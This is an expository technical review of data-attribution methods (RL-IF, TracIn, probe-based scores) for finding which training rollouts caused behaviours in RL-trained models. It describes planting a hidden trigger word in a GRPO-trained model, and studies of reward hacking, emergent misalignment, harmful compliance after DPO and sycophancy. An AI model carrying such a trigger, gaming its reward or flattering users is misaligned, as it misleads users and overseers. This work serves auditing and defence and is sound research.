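Restarting training from a checkpoint, with and without some of the data, takes a lot of compute for a large language model but little for a simulated robot. Liu and colleagues did this on control tasks and compared the measured effects with scores from TracIn and their own estimator, RL-IF. As in the PPO experiments of Hu and colleagues, each score is for a record of a single action, not a whole rollout.

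### The leave-one-out effect and RL-IF

Liu and colleagues remove one use of a record at a time. Let $\theta_T$ be the final parameters of the actual run, and $\theta_T^{-z}$ the parameters that training would have reached if one update had left out record $z$. The leave-one-out effect on the target function $f$ is

$$\text{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_T^{-z}) - f(\theta_T)$$

After a record is removed, the altered policy samples its own later rollouts rather than replaying the original ones. Removing a record that raised the target lowers the target, so that record has a negative effect.

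Measuring this effect for every record would take a separate training run for each use. RL-IF instead estimates how the record's contribution to the parameters changes over the rest of training. Call this contribution $\delta$. Just after the update it equals $(\eta/b)\,g_z$, where $b$ is the size of the minibatch and $g_z$ is the direction in which the record pushed the parameters. Each later update then changes it:

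$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta + \eta S\,\delta_{\text{start}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{b}\sum_x g_x \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_x \mid s_x)^\top$$

The first term is the optimization effect. $H$ is the Hessian of the PPO loss on that update's minibatch, so $H\delta$ is the first-order change in the gradient when the parameters shift by $\delta$. The second term is the sampling effect. $\delta_{\text{start}}$ is the contribution at the start of the current round, when the policy collects its rollouts, and $S$ estimates how the update changes because the shifted policy samples actions at different rates. This term is absent in the record's own round because the rollouts already exist. At the end of training, the estimated leave-one-out effect is $-\nabla f(\theta_T) \cdot \delta_T$.

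The program doesn't have to store these matrices, since it uses only their products with vectors. It starts with the target's gradient at the end of training and carries it back through the updates. A single backward pass gives the scores of all the records.

TracIn uses only the first value of $\delta$. It replaces every factor $I - \eta H$ with the identity, drops the sampling term, and computes the target's gradient at the step where training used the record rather than at the end of training.

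The earlier one-parameter run, in which about 100 rewarded rollouts raised a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, shows how much this can matter. The first rollout moved the logit by 0.05 when the target's gradient was 0.5, so its TracIn score was 0.025. The target's gradient had fallen to 0.1 by the end of the run, and using that value reduces the estimate to 0.005. The Hessian factors also shrink the rollout's contribution to the logit from 0.05 to about 0.01, because a policy that starts slightly behind takes slightly larger steps. Together, these corrections reduce the estimate to 0.001, which is how much the target actually falls when the first rollout is left out.

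### The retraining comparison

Removing one record from a control task usually has a tiny effect that random variation between runs can hide. Liu and colleagues therefore removed many records at once, retraining without each of many random subsets of the data. They then computed a *linear datamodeling score*, the rank correlation across subsets between the sum of the removed records' attribution scores and the measured effect of removing them. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a useless one.

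The researchers used two rounds of PPO training on Ant-v4 (a simulated four-legged robot) and HalfCheetah-v4. For each of 100 subsets of 4,096 records, they retrained 32 times with newly sampled later rollouts and averaged the change in validation loss. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

| Attribution score | Ant-v4 | HalfCheetah-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
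| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both tasks, but the advantage is uncertain. If the ± figures are independent standard errors, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors on Ant and 1.7 on HalfCheetah. On Ant, TracIn's result is indistinguishable from zero.

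All the correlations are low. Even 0.218 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in the ranks, though part of the remaining variation is noise in the measured effects, which no score could predict. Each subset also appears to contain half of the data from the two rounds, since a round produces 4,096 records with the settings listed for these tasks. A first-order estimate for single records may not predict the effect of removing so many records well, because it ignores how they interact.

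The optimizer may be another reason. RL-IF's derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the Ant and HalfCheetah runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Deng and colleagues tested the same mismatch at this learning rate on fixed datasets. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with retraining from 0.122 to 0.511 for one small image classifier, but only from 0.242 to 0.294 for another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a version derived for adaptive optimizers would have a sounder basis.

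### Does changed sampling matter?

The two versions of RL-IF performed almost identically, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling effect adds little beyond the optimization effect. The experiment supports this only for a short period of training, because it covered just two rounds. A record from the first round could affect sampling once, and a record from the second round couldn't affect it at all.

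Such a test would miss a sampling effect that grows slowly. In the earlier example of a policy with a single logit and a rare rewarded behavior, an early rollout's effect grew about 90-fold as the behavior's probability rose from 0.1% to 10%. With a learning rate of 1, this growth takes about 1,000 rounds. The first round increases the effect by only 0.1%, so a comparison that stopped there would show that sampling hardly mattered.

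PPO's probability ratio makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose a recorded action was sampled with probability 0.20, and the altered policy gives it probability 0.22. When the altered policy trains on the recorded action, the ratio is 1.1, so the action counts 10% more. If the altered policy sampled new data instead, it would choose this action 10% more often, which on average has the same effect on the update. The optimization-only version of RL-IF differentiates this ratio, so it already includes the effect of changed action probabilities.

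The full version seems to count this effect twice. Its sampling term includes the change in action probabilities but not the matching change in the ratio's denominator. Including that second change would cancel the term for the reward part of the loss. In the single-logit example with PPO's ratio, the Hessian and the sampling term each produce the 0.1% growth per round, and the full version adds them together. The close agreement on Ant and HalfCheetah therefore suggests that changed action probabilities mattered little over one round, but it isn't a comparison between including sampling and leaving it out.

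Neither version includes the policy's effect on which situations it reaches. In principle, the sampling term should use the joint probability of the situation and the action, but Liu and colleagues approximate it with the probability of the action alone. If Ant takes a different step early in an episode, its position differs in every later record. Likewise, a language model's later tokens all continue from its first few words. The retraining runs include these changes because they sample new rollouts, so the absence of these changes from both versions may also help explain the low correlations.

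A second experiment gave a different result. In the grid game FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues measured the effects of removing single records over two rounds, using 256 retraining runs, and again let later rollouts change. This time they report ordinary Pearson correlations:

| Attribution score | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
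| RL-IF, both effects | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

The sampling term appears to help here, and TracIn did slightly better than the optimization-only version. The methods ranked in the same order on the two-armed bandit, where TracIn was closer to the truth than replay. But the full version leads the optimization-only version by only about 1.4 standard errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues relate the contrast between tasks to the curvature of the loss, measured as the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. The curvature was 1.3 in FrozenLake, 65 in HalfCheetah and 2,400 in Ant. They multiply the learning rate by the typical size of the log-probability gradients and divide by the curvature. The result is about 18,000 times as large in FrozenLake as in Ant. However, their bound on the sampling effect doesn't include this division when steps are small, and without it the ratio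 is only about 10.

The limit provides little assurance about these runs. Its slow-growing form requires a falling learning rate, but the experiments list only one rate per task. It also requires the product of learning rate, curvature and number of updates to be below 1 in the first of the later rounds. Training on Ant makes 20 passes over each batch, so the product is at least 0.0001 × 2,400 × 20 = 4.8. A separate guarantee of RL-IF's accuracy does not apply to Ant for the same reason.

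The KL penalty, which here ties the policy to the sampling policy, may also have kept the sampling effect small, because a strong penalty limits how far one round can move the policy and so how much the next round's rollouts can change. The penalty's strength was 5 for Ant, 1 for HalfCheetah and 0 for FrozenLake. Liu and colleagues chose the penalty over clipping because clipping makes the gradient change abruptly, which a first-order estimate handles badly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about runs that use clipping, and weaker still about runs that let the policy move freely for hundreds of rounds.

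### Scores over longer horizons

TracIn becomes less accurate over several rounds even when later rollouts stay fixed. Liu and colleagues compared TracIn and RL-IF scores with the measured effects of removing records, following each effect for one to five rounds (the *horizon*). They trained on the recorded rollouts throughout, which excluded the sampling effect. Both methods correlated highly with the measured effects at a horizon of one round. At longer horizons TracIn failed, while RL-IF's correlation declined slowly.

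Four of the same researchers had studied this fixed-data setting in an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the target using rollouts from a later, better-performing policy and removed records while keeping every recorded batch fixed. Scores that accounted for later updates correlated strongly with the results of retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* classifies this work as replay. The strong correlation is therefore evidence that one can estimate the optimization effect over several rounds. It doesn't conflict with the weak correlations on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the rollouts changed.

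A record's effect can change sign as the horizon grows. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues show two records that seemed harmful over a short horizon but helped in the long run. They say that an action that stabilizes the lander can look harmful at first, and that the reverse also happens.

Later updates can reverse the sign of a record's effect even when sampling does not change. Suppose a record changes two parameters, and the first change raises the target by 2 units while the second lowers it by 3. The immediate effect is −1. If the loss curves sharply along the second parameter, later updates may undo two thirds of the second change and almost none of the first. The effect is then about 2 − 1 = +1. TracIn would still give the record a score of −1, because it measures the immediate effect of the update rather than the effect on the final policy.

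Two records are weak evidence, especially since single-record effects are so noisy. But Liu and colleagues also found that single-round scores tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode. An auditor who relied on these scores could therefore favor late records in every episode. Computing the scores over several horizons would show which records' scores depend on the horizon.

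### Filtering with RINSE

Liu and colleagues used the optimization-only version of RL-IF in a filtering method called RINSE. RINSE trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, and removes a set fraction of those with the most negative scores. It then restores the policy from before those rounds and retrains it on the remaining records, without collecting new ones.

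The table compares RINSE with the single-round filter of Hu and colleagues. Each figure is the average amount of data or time a method needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of ordinary PPO's best performance, as a percentage of what PPO needed.

| Task | Data, single-round filter | Data, RINSE | Time, single-round filter | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
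| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE needed the least data on every task. Its time savings were smaller because scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer, and on Ant and FrozenLake it was slower than ordinary PPO. Longer windows improved the selection up to about five rounds, and then the benefit leveled off.

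The scores may not account for all of the improvement. RINSE ends a window early when the policy's return falls, then uses filtered data to repeat the update that caused the fall. Training on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic with fixed-length windows, so ending windows early clearly contributes. A random filter with the same windows and restarts would show how much the scores add, but Liu and colleagues mention matching only the fraction of records removed.

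They also applied RINSE to the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B, which they trained for 300 rounds to write less toxic text. Each round used 64 responses of 30 tokens, and each window covered two rounds. Measured in running time, RINSE reduced toxicity on test prompts more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter. At equal toxicity, the model trained with RINSE wrote text that was no less fluent or varied than that of the ordinary run.

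The measure of test toxicity is questionable, though. Liu and colleagues used a different classifier for testing, in case the policy had merely learned to satisfy the training classifier. But the test classifier comes from DaNLP, a toolkit for Danish, while the test prompts are English comments from Wikipedia. RINSE also earned higher rewards from the training classifier, so the speedup probably isn't just a product of the test measure, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report no comparison of the language model's scores with the effects of removing individual responses, so the accuracy of its ranking is untested.

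## A planted trigger in a GRPO-trained language model

Checking an attribution ranking requires knowing which rollouts were responsible for a behavior, and nobody knows this for most language model behaviors. Nautiyal therefore planted a behavior in a small model, answering "QZXBT" to the nonsense word "frobnitz", and recorded which rollouts earned a bonus for it. He then compared those rollouts with the rankings from TracInCP and several other methods.

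### Planting the behavior

Training began with 200 supervised warm-up steps on ten examples that paired "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The 1,000 GRPO updates followed, each on 16 rollouts and with no KL penalty. During the first 200 updates, a program picked half of the rollouts at random and added 8 to the reward of each one that contained "QZXBT". These boosted rollouts are the ground truth. Nautiyal deliberately kept the cause concentrated, because an attribution method can only be tested when there is a cause to find.

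He measured the behavior on 20 test prompts that contained "frobnitz" but no instruction to answer "QZXBT". In three runs that differed only in their random seed, the trained models gave the planted answer on 100%, 40% and 70% of these prompts.

About 47% of the rollouts in the early window received the bonus in two of the runs, and 43% in the third. Only half were eligible, so roughly 94% and 86% of the eligible ones must have contained the word. The policy was therefore already giving the planted answer most of the time while the bonus was active. This complicates the ground truth, because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose the bonus is the only difference in reward, two of four responses receive it, and a response has an alignment of 0.1 with the target if it contains "QZXBT" and 0 if it doesn't. With a learning rate of 1, the scores are:

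| Responses containing "QZXBT" | Each boosted response | The other two | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | +0.025 | −0.025 and −0.025 | 0 |
| Three of four | +0.025 | −0.025 and 0 | +0.025 |

The first group rewards and punishes the same answer equally, so the model learns nothing about the word from it. If responses were independent, 55% to 78% of the early groups would have been like this. The ground truth still counts the boosted rollouts in these groups as causes, just like those in the second group.

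### Did the boosted rollouts cause the behavior?

Nautiyal checked this by retraining in an earlier, similar setup, where the bonus applied throughout training instead of only in the first 200 updates. The table shows how far the rate of the planted answer fell when he left out a set of rollouts.

| Rollouts left out | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boosted rollouts | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
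| Equally many random others | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With 20 test prompts, these drops correspond to seven, three and six prompts. This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts mattered as a set, but it can't show which ones did. The random control is also a fairly weak comparison, since it matched the number of rollouts but not their advantages or gradient sizes.

On seed 0, the model trained without the boosted rollouts still gave the planted answer on 65% of the prompts. Nautiyal attributes this 65% to the warm-up, and reinforcement learning added the other 35 points. TracIn scores for the GRPO rollouts can't account for the warm-up's share because they add up only to the change during the GRPO run.

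These retraining runs predate Nautiyal's checks that each run had started fresh and counted all its rollouts. Those checks caught one run that had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the two sets of records. He therefore can't rule out a similar fault in the earlier runs, though it would have to produce the same pattern on all three seeds.

### Scores for whole training steps

The first comparison used one saved gradient per update, computed on the whole batch, so all 16 rollouts in an update had the same score. To measure precision, Nautiyal took as many top-ranked rollouts as there were boosted ones, about 1,500 of the 16,000, and calculated the fraction that were boosted. Tied rollouts shared the credit.

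He compared TracInCP with GAS, which uses cosine similarity, and with a simplified form of TRAK, a method that also corrects for correlations between the training gradients. As a control, he ranked the updates by gradient size alone, with no target function.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
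| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

TracInCP reached more than four times chance, but the control did about as well without any information about "QZXBT" and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Random bonuses give most groups mixed rewards, which enlarges GRPO's gradients, so the early updates stood out regardless of the target.

Nautiyal concludes that the methods had mostly identified which updates trained the model. The GAS result fits this explanation. GAS had the same precision as the plain dot product to three decimals, even though it uses a cosine, which ignores gradient length. It can't have gained from ranking larger gradients higher, but it could still distinguish an update with a gradient from one without. A method that placed 85% of its top-ranked rollouts in the early window, picked at random within it, would have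 a precision of about 0.40 on seed 0.

The advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the early window:

| Method, early window only | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | 0.472 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| GAS | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| Random ranking | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Chance | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

This failure was unavoidable because all 16 rollouts in an update share one gradient, so no formula can rank the boosted ones above the others. The best possible ranking, which puts the updates with the most boosted rollouts first, would reach only 0.582, 0.572 and 0.551 on the three seeds. The result is therefore little evidence about whether TracIn can find individual rollouts. Even a perfectly accurate score for each update might not increase with the number of boosted rollouts, since a group in which every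 response contains the word makes no net contribution.

Nautiyal also included a baseline modeled on the single-round method of Hu and colleagues. Its precision was zero on every seed because it selected rollouts from late in training, when none were boosted. Hu and colleagues designed their scores to compare records within a round, so the method did not suit this question.

### Scores for single responses

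Computing a separate gradient for each response avoids ties. Nautiyal did this for new groups of responses, sampled from the step-100 checkpoint of each run. He then measured how often a method ranked a response with "QZXBT" above one without it in the same group. This measure, AUC, is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

The model had not been trained on the new responses, and their labels show only whether they contain the word. The test therefore measures whether gradients can be used to recognize the behavior, which is easier than identifying the rollouts that taught it to the model. Nautiyal ran this test only for GAS, after subtracting each group's average gradient, and for a few simple baselines. He did not test TracInCP or TRAK on single responses.

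The simplest baseline was fluency, the average log-probability of a response's tokens. By step 100, 91% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT" in two of the runs and 82% in the third, so the model gave responses without it a low probability. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. On all three checkpoints, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method computed on the same responses. Any score that tracks how typical a response is can therefore appear to detect the behavior.

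Nautiyal used a linear fit within the group to remove the part of each score that fluency could predict. His target was the contrast between two sentences that differed only in the trained word. The table shows the AUC after this adjustment, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Seed | GAS | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
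| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Gradient size worked on seeds 0 and 2, and gradient direction worked on seeds 1 and 2. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had required direction to clearly beat both chance and gradient size. No seed met this standard. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide, just over his limit of 0.15.

He then sampled new responses from two of the same checkpoints. For seed 1, the AUC of GAS fell from 0.624 to 0.526 and the new interval included 0.5, so the verdict for the same model changed. For seed 0, the AUC fell from 0.486 to 0.446. Nautiyal considers this instability his most useful finding, because studies of attribution in reinforcement learning usually report a single run.

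The changed verdict for seed 1 is weak evidence of instability. If the second sample was about as precise as the first, the two results differ by about 1.8 standard errors, which is within ordinary sampling noise, and their average, 0.575, would still be above chance. The difference between seeds is less likely to be noise, since the first results for seeds 0 and 2 are about 2.9 standard errors apart. Larger samples would reduce the noise from sampling responses, but only more training runs could show how often direction works.

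### The gradient of the trigger word

Nautiyal obtained one result on all three seeds by computing gradients for only the tokens of "QZXBT" and comparing them with two versions of the target. The in-context target came from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses. The constructed target placed the word at the start of a reply, where the model did not normally put it.

| Seed | Cosine with in-context target | Cosine with constructed target |
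|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | +0.114 | +0.002 |
| 2 | +0.295 | −0.111 |

The in-context cosines are far larger than the error of about 0.004 from compressing the gradients. On seed 2, the constructed target points the wrong way, so a ranking based on it could favor rollouts that worked against the behavior. An auditor studying the phrase "all tests pass" should therefore take the target from real transcripts in which the model made the claim, rather than paste the phrase into an empty reply.

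Scoring a whole response can easily obscure such a signal. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose gradients are equally long and orthogonal to each other. If one token's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target and the other 99 are orthogonal to the target, the whole response's gradient has a cosine of only 0.02. Nautiyal suggests scoring the tokens that carry a behavior instead of whole rollouts.

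The evidence for this is still preliminary. The in-context target is made from gradients of "QZXBT", so the alignment mainly shows that the word's gradients are similar across sentences, not that they identify the rollouts that taught the model the word. The model also uses the same parameters to read and write a token, which may make the signal exceptionally clear for a single unusual word, and a behavior such as flattery has no such word to isolate.

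### What a fair test of the full score would need

Nautiyal's step-level test merged 16 rollouts into one score, and his response-level test used cosines on responses that were not used in training. Neither tested the full TracIn score for a single rollout. The work is a preprint by one author and covers one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one reinforcement-learning algorithm and one planted word. Its warnings about gradient size, fluency and context are useful to anyone building such a test, but the results are not evidence that the full score fails.

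The full score would probably do well on this trigger simply because of the sign of the advantage. When every response in a group contains "QZXBT", the boosted responses have positive advantages and the others have negative ones, so the sign separates them without any gradient. Nautiyal acknowledges that searching for the word and multiplying by the advantage nearly reproduces his ground truth. A gradient method has to beat this baseline to justify its extra computation.

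A harder test would plant a cause that doesn't look like its effect. For example, the reward could penalize the reply "I don't know that word" without any rule about "QZXBT". Training would then discourage the main alternative to the planted answer, and the planted answer could become more common through rollouts that a keyword search would miss.

The experiment would score each original rollout at the update that used it, accounting for Adam, and confirm that the scores add up to the actual change in the target. It would then remove the highest-scoring rollouts and retrain, letting the altered policy sample its own later rollouts. Liu and colleagues did this in their control tasks, but their thousands of retraining runs would take too much compute for most language models. Comparing one high-scoring set with one control set, matched for advantage and gradient size, would take 60 retraining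 runs with three seeds and ten repeats per seed.

Twenty prompts are also too few to measure the behavior precisely. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error with 20 prompts is 11 percentage points, which is larger than many effects worth finding. With 500 prompts, it is about 2 points. If the removal had a different effect than the scores predicted, a second set of runs on the recorded later rollouts would help show whether changed sampling or an error in the scores was the cause.

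### Broad dispositions from reinforcement learning

Auditors often care about a general tendency rather than a single word. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reasoning models that became broadly misaligned after training with graders that rewarded incorrect answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar spread from reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward, using four or five separate training runs per setting. *Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding to harmless rewards. According to Nautiyal,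 Jørgenvåg and colleagues also needed a supervised warm-up of roughly 100 examples before the model could learn the behavior through GRPO.

Attribution would be most useful when the rewards are harmless, because there may be no obviously bad rollouts to search for. Its results would also be hardest to check in that case, because nobody has a list of the rollouts responsible. No published study appears to have tested TracIn scores against retraining for a disposition learned from harmless rewards.

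There is better evidence from supervised fine-tuning. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were misaligned. They ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained, with 12 runs per condition:

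| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The scores in the table come from an influence-function method. A simpler method, cosine similarity between gradients at the last checkpoint, worked nearly as well. The target resembled the gradient of a behavior's rate. To compute it, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, had another model grade them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the question's average. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel.

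Gradients can therefore rank examples by their effect on a broad disposition, at least on a fixed dataset. An example's length or loss predicted this effect poorly, so a simple confound is less likely to explain the ranking. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced misalignment by only about 5 percentage points, so most of the misalignment came from the other examples. The ranking may also partly reflect how strongly each example teaches bad advice in general, because models trained on only the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often within the original domain.

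### Data that resembles a behavior may not teach it

An auditor could skip the gradients and look for training examples that display the disposition. Paulo and colleagues tested something close to this with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. In an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did. Some bad examples evidently affect misalignment more than others, and a harmfulness label doesn't show which ones.

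Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a larger mismatch. They identified directions in four models' activations that could make the models misaligned when strengthened. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the directions most, and many of these featured villains, manipulation or domination. Fine-tuning on documents retrieved for one direction usually strengthened it, but fine-tuning on documents rewritten as conversations, without changing their content, did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. With synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with far less incoherence.

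The documents moved an internal signal associated with misalignment without producing much misaligned behavior. An auditor who used that signal as the target function could find data that raised the target and still be wrong about the behavior. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational because they can't tell whether the documents helped create these directions during pretraining.

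### Probe-based attribution

Some recent methods replace gradients with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Their method has three steps:

1. It takes responses that show the behavior and responses that don't, and subtracts the average activations of the second kind from those of the first.
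2. It makes the same subtraction for each training pair, preferred response minus rejected response.
3. It ranks the pairs by the cosine between the two differences.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how scores of this type are related to gradient dot products. Let $v$ be the direction in activation space that represents a concept, and use the activation along $v$ as the target function. The dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$ is

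$$v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top \, \nabla_a \ell(z) \;\approx\; v^\top \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and each $J$ is a matrix that describes how they change with the parameters. The approximation replaces the product of the two matrices with the identity. A further step replaces the gradient on the right with a difference in activations, between the training response and the model's own response to the same prompt. Both steps are crude, but they avoid computing gradients for all the parameters. For 1,000 examples, the activation difference took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an influence function.

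Xiao and Aranguri applied their method to a fault they discovered in OLMo 2. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.63% of responses to their test prompts. They ranked the 378,341 training pairs, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. The table compares their method with LESS, the Adam-based variant of TracIn.

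| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Probe-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 5.13% |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 2.86% |

The probe-based method did best overall. It cut the fault by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs cut it by 78%. The gradient method did better with the smallest removal. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking. But their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs, and the random removals alone range from 6.67% to 8.18%. They also computed the LESS gradients in a separate, smaller run on 5% of the data, so the comparison doesn't test gradients traced through the actual training.

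Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabeled, with the preferred response complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. The cause was therefore fairly concentrated, and someone reading the pairs could see it. Xiao and Aranguri did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback. In GRPO, the natural equivalent of a preference pair would be the rewarded responses in a group minus the punished ones, but this would also need to be checked by retraining.

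### When the cause is spread over the whole dataset

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the same probe-based method failed on sycophancy. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, and removing the 60,000 highest-ranked of about 260,000 training pairs did not reduce it.

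Hardly any of the pairs could demonstrate the behavior, since only 11 contained a factual correction by the user and none showed the model wrongly giving in. The signal seems to come from small differences between the models that wrote the responses. In half of the dataset, a large, more sycophantic model wrote the preferred responses and a small, less sycophantic model wrote the rejected ones. Training on that half produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

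About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves far more than that, so even a perfectly accurate attribution method might fail this filtering test. TracIn could correctly give every pair a small positive score, with the scores adding up to the whole rise in sycophancy, and removing the highest-ranked pairs would still change little because the cause would be spread across the whole dataset.

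Blank and colleagues studied DPO, and the sycophancy rate stayed about the same during the reinforcement learning that followed. In GRPO, one policy writes all the responses in a group, so the signal can't come from differences between the models that wrote them. But a reward model that gives slightly higher rewards for agreement could have a similar effect, because the more agreeable responses in each group would be a little more likely to receive a positive advantage. Each group's total score would then be slightly positive on average, while individual responses would have much larger positive and negative scores. An auditor would be more likely to notice this by adding up group totals over many rounds than by listing the highest-scoring rollouts.
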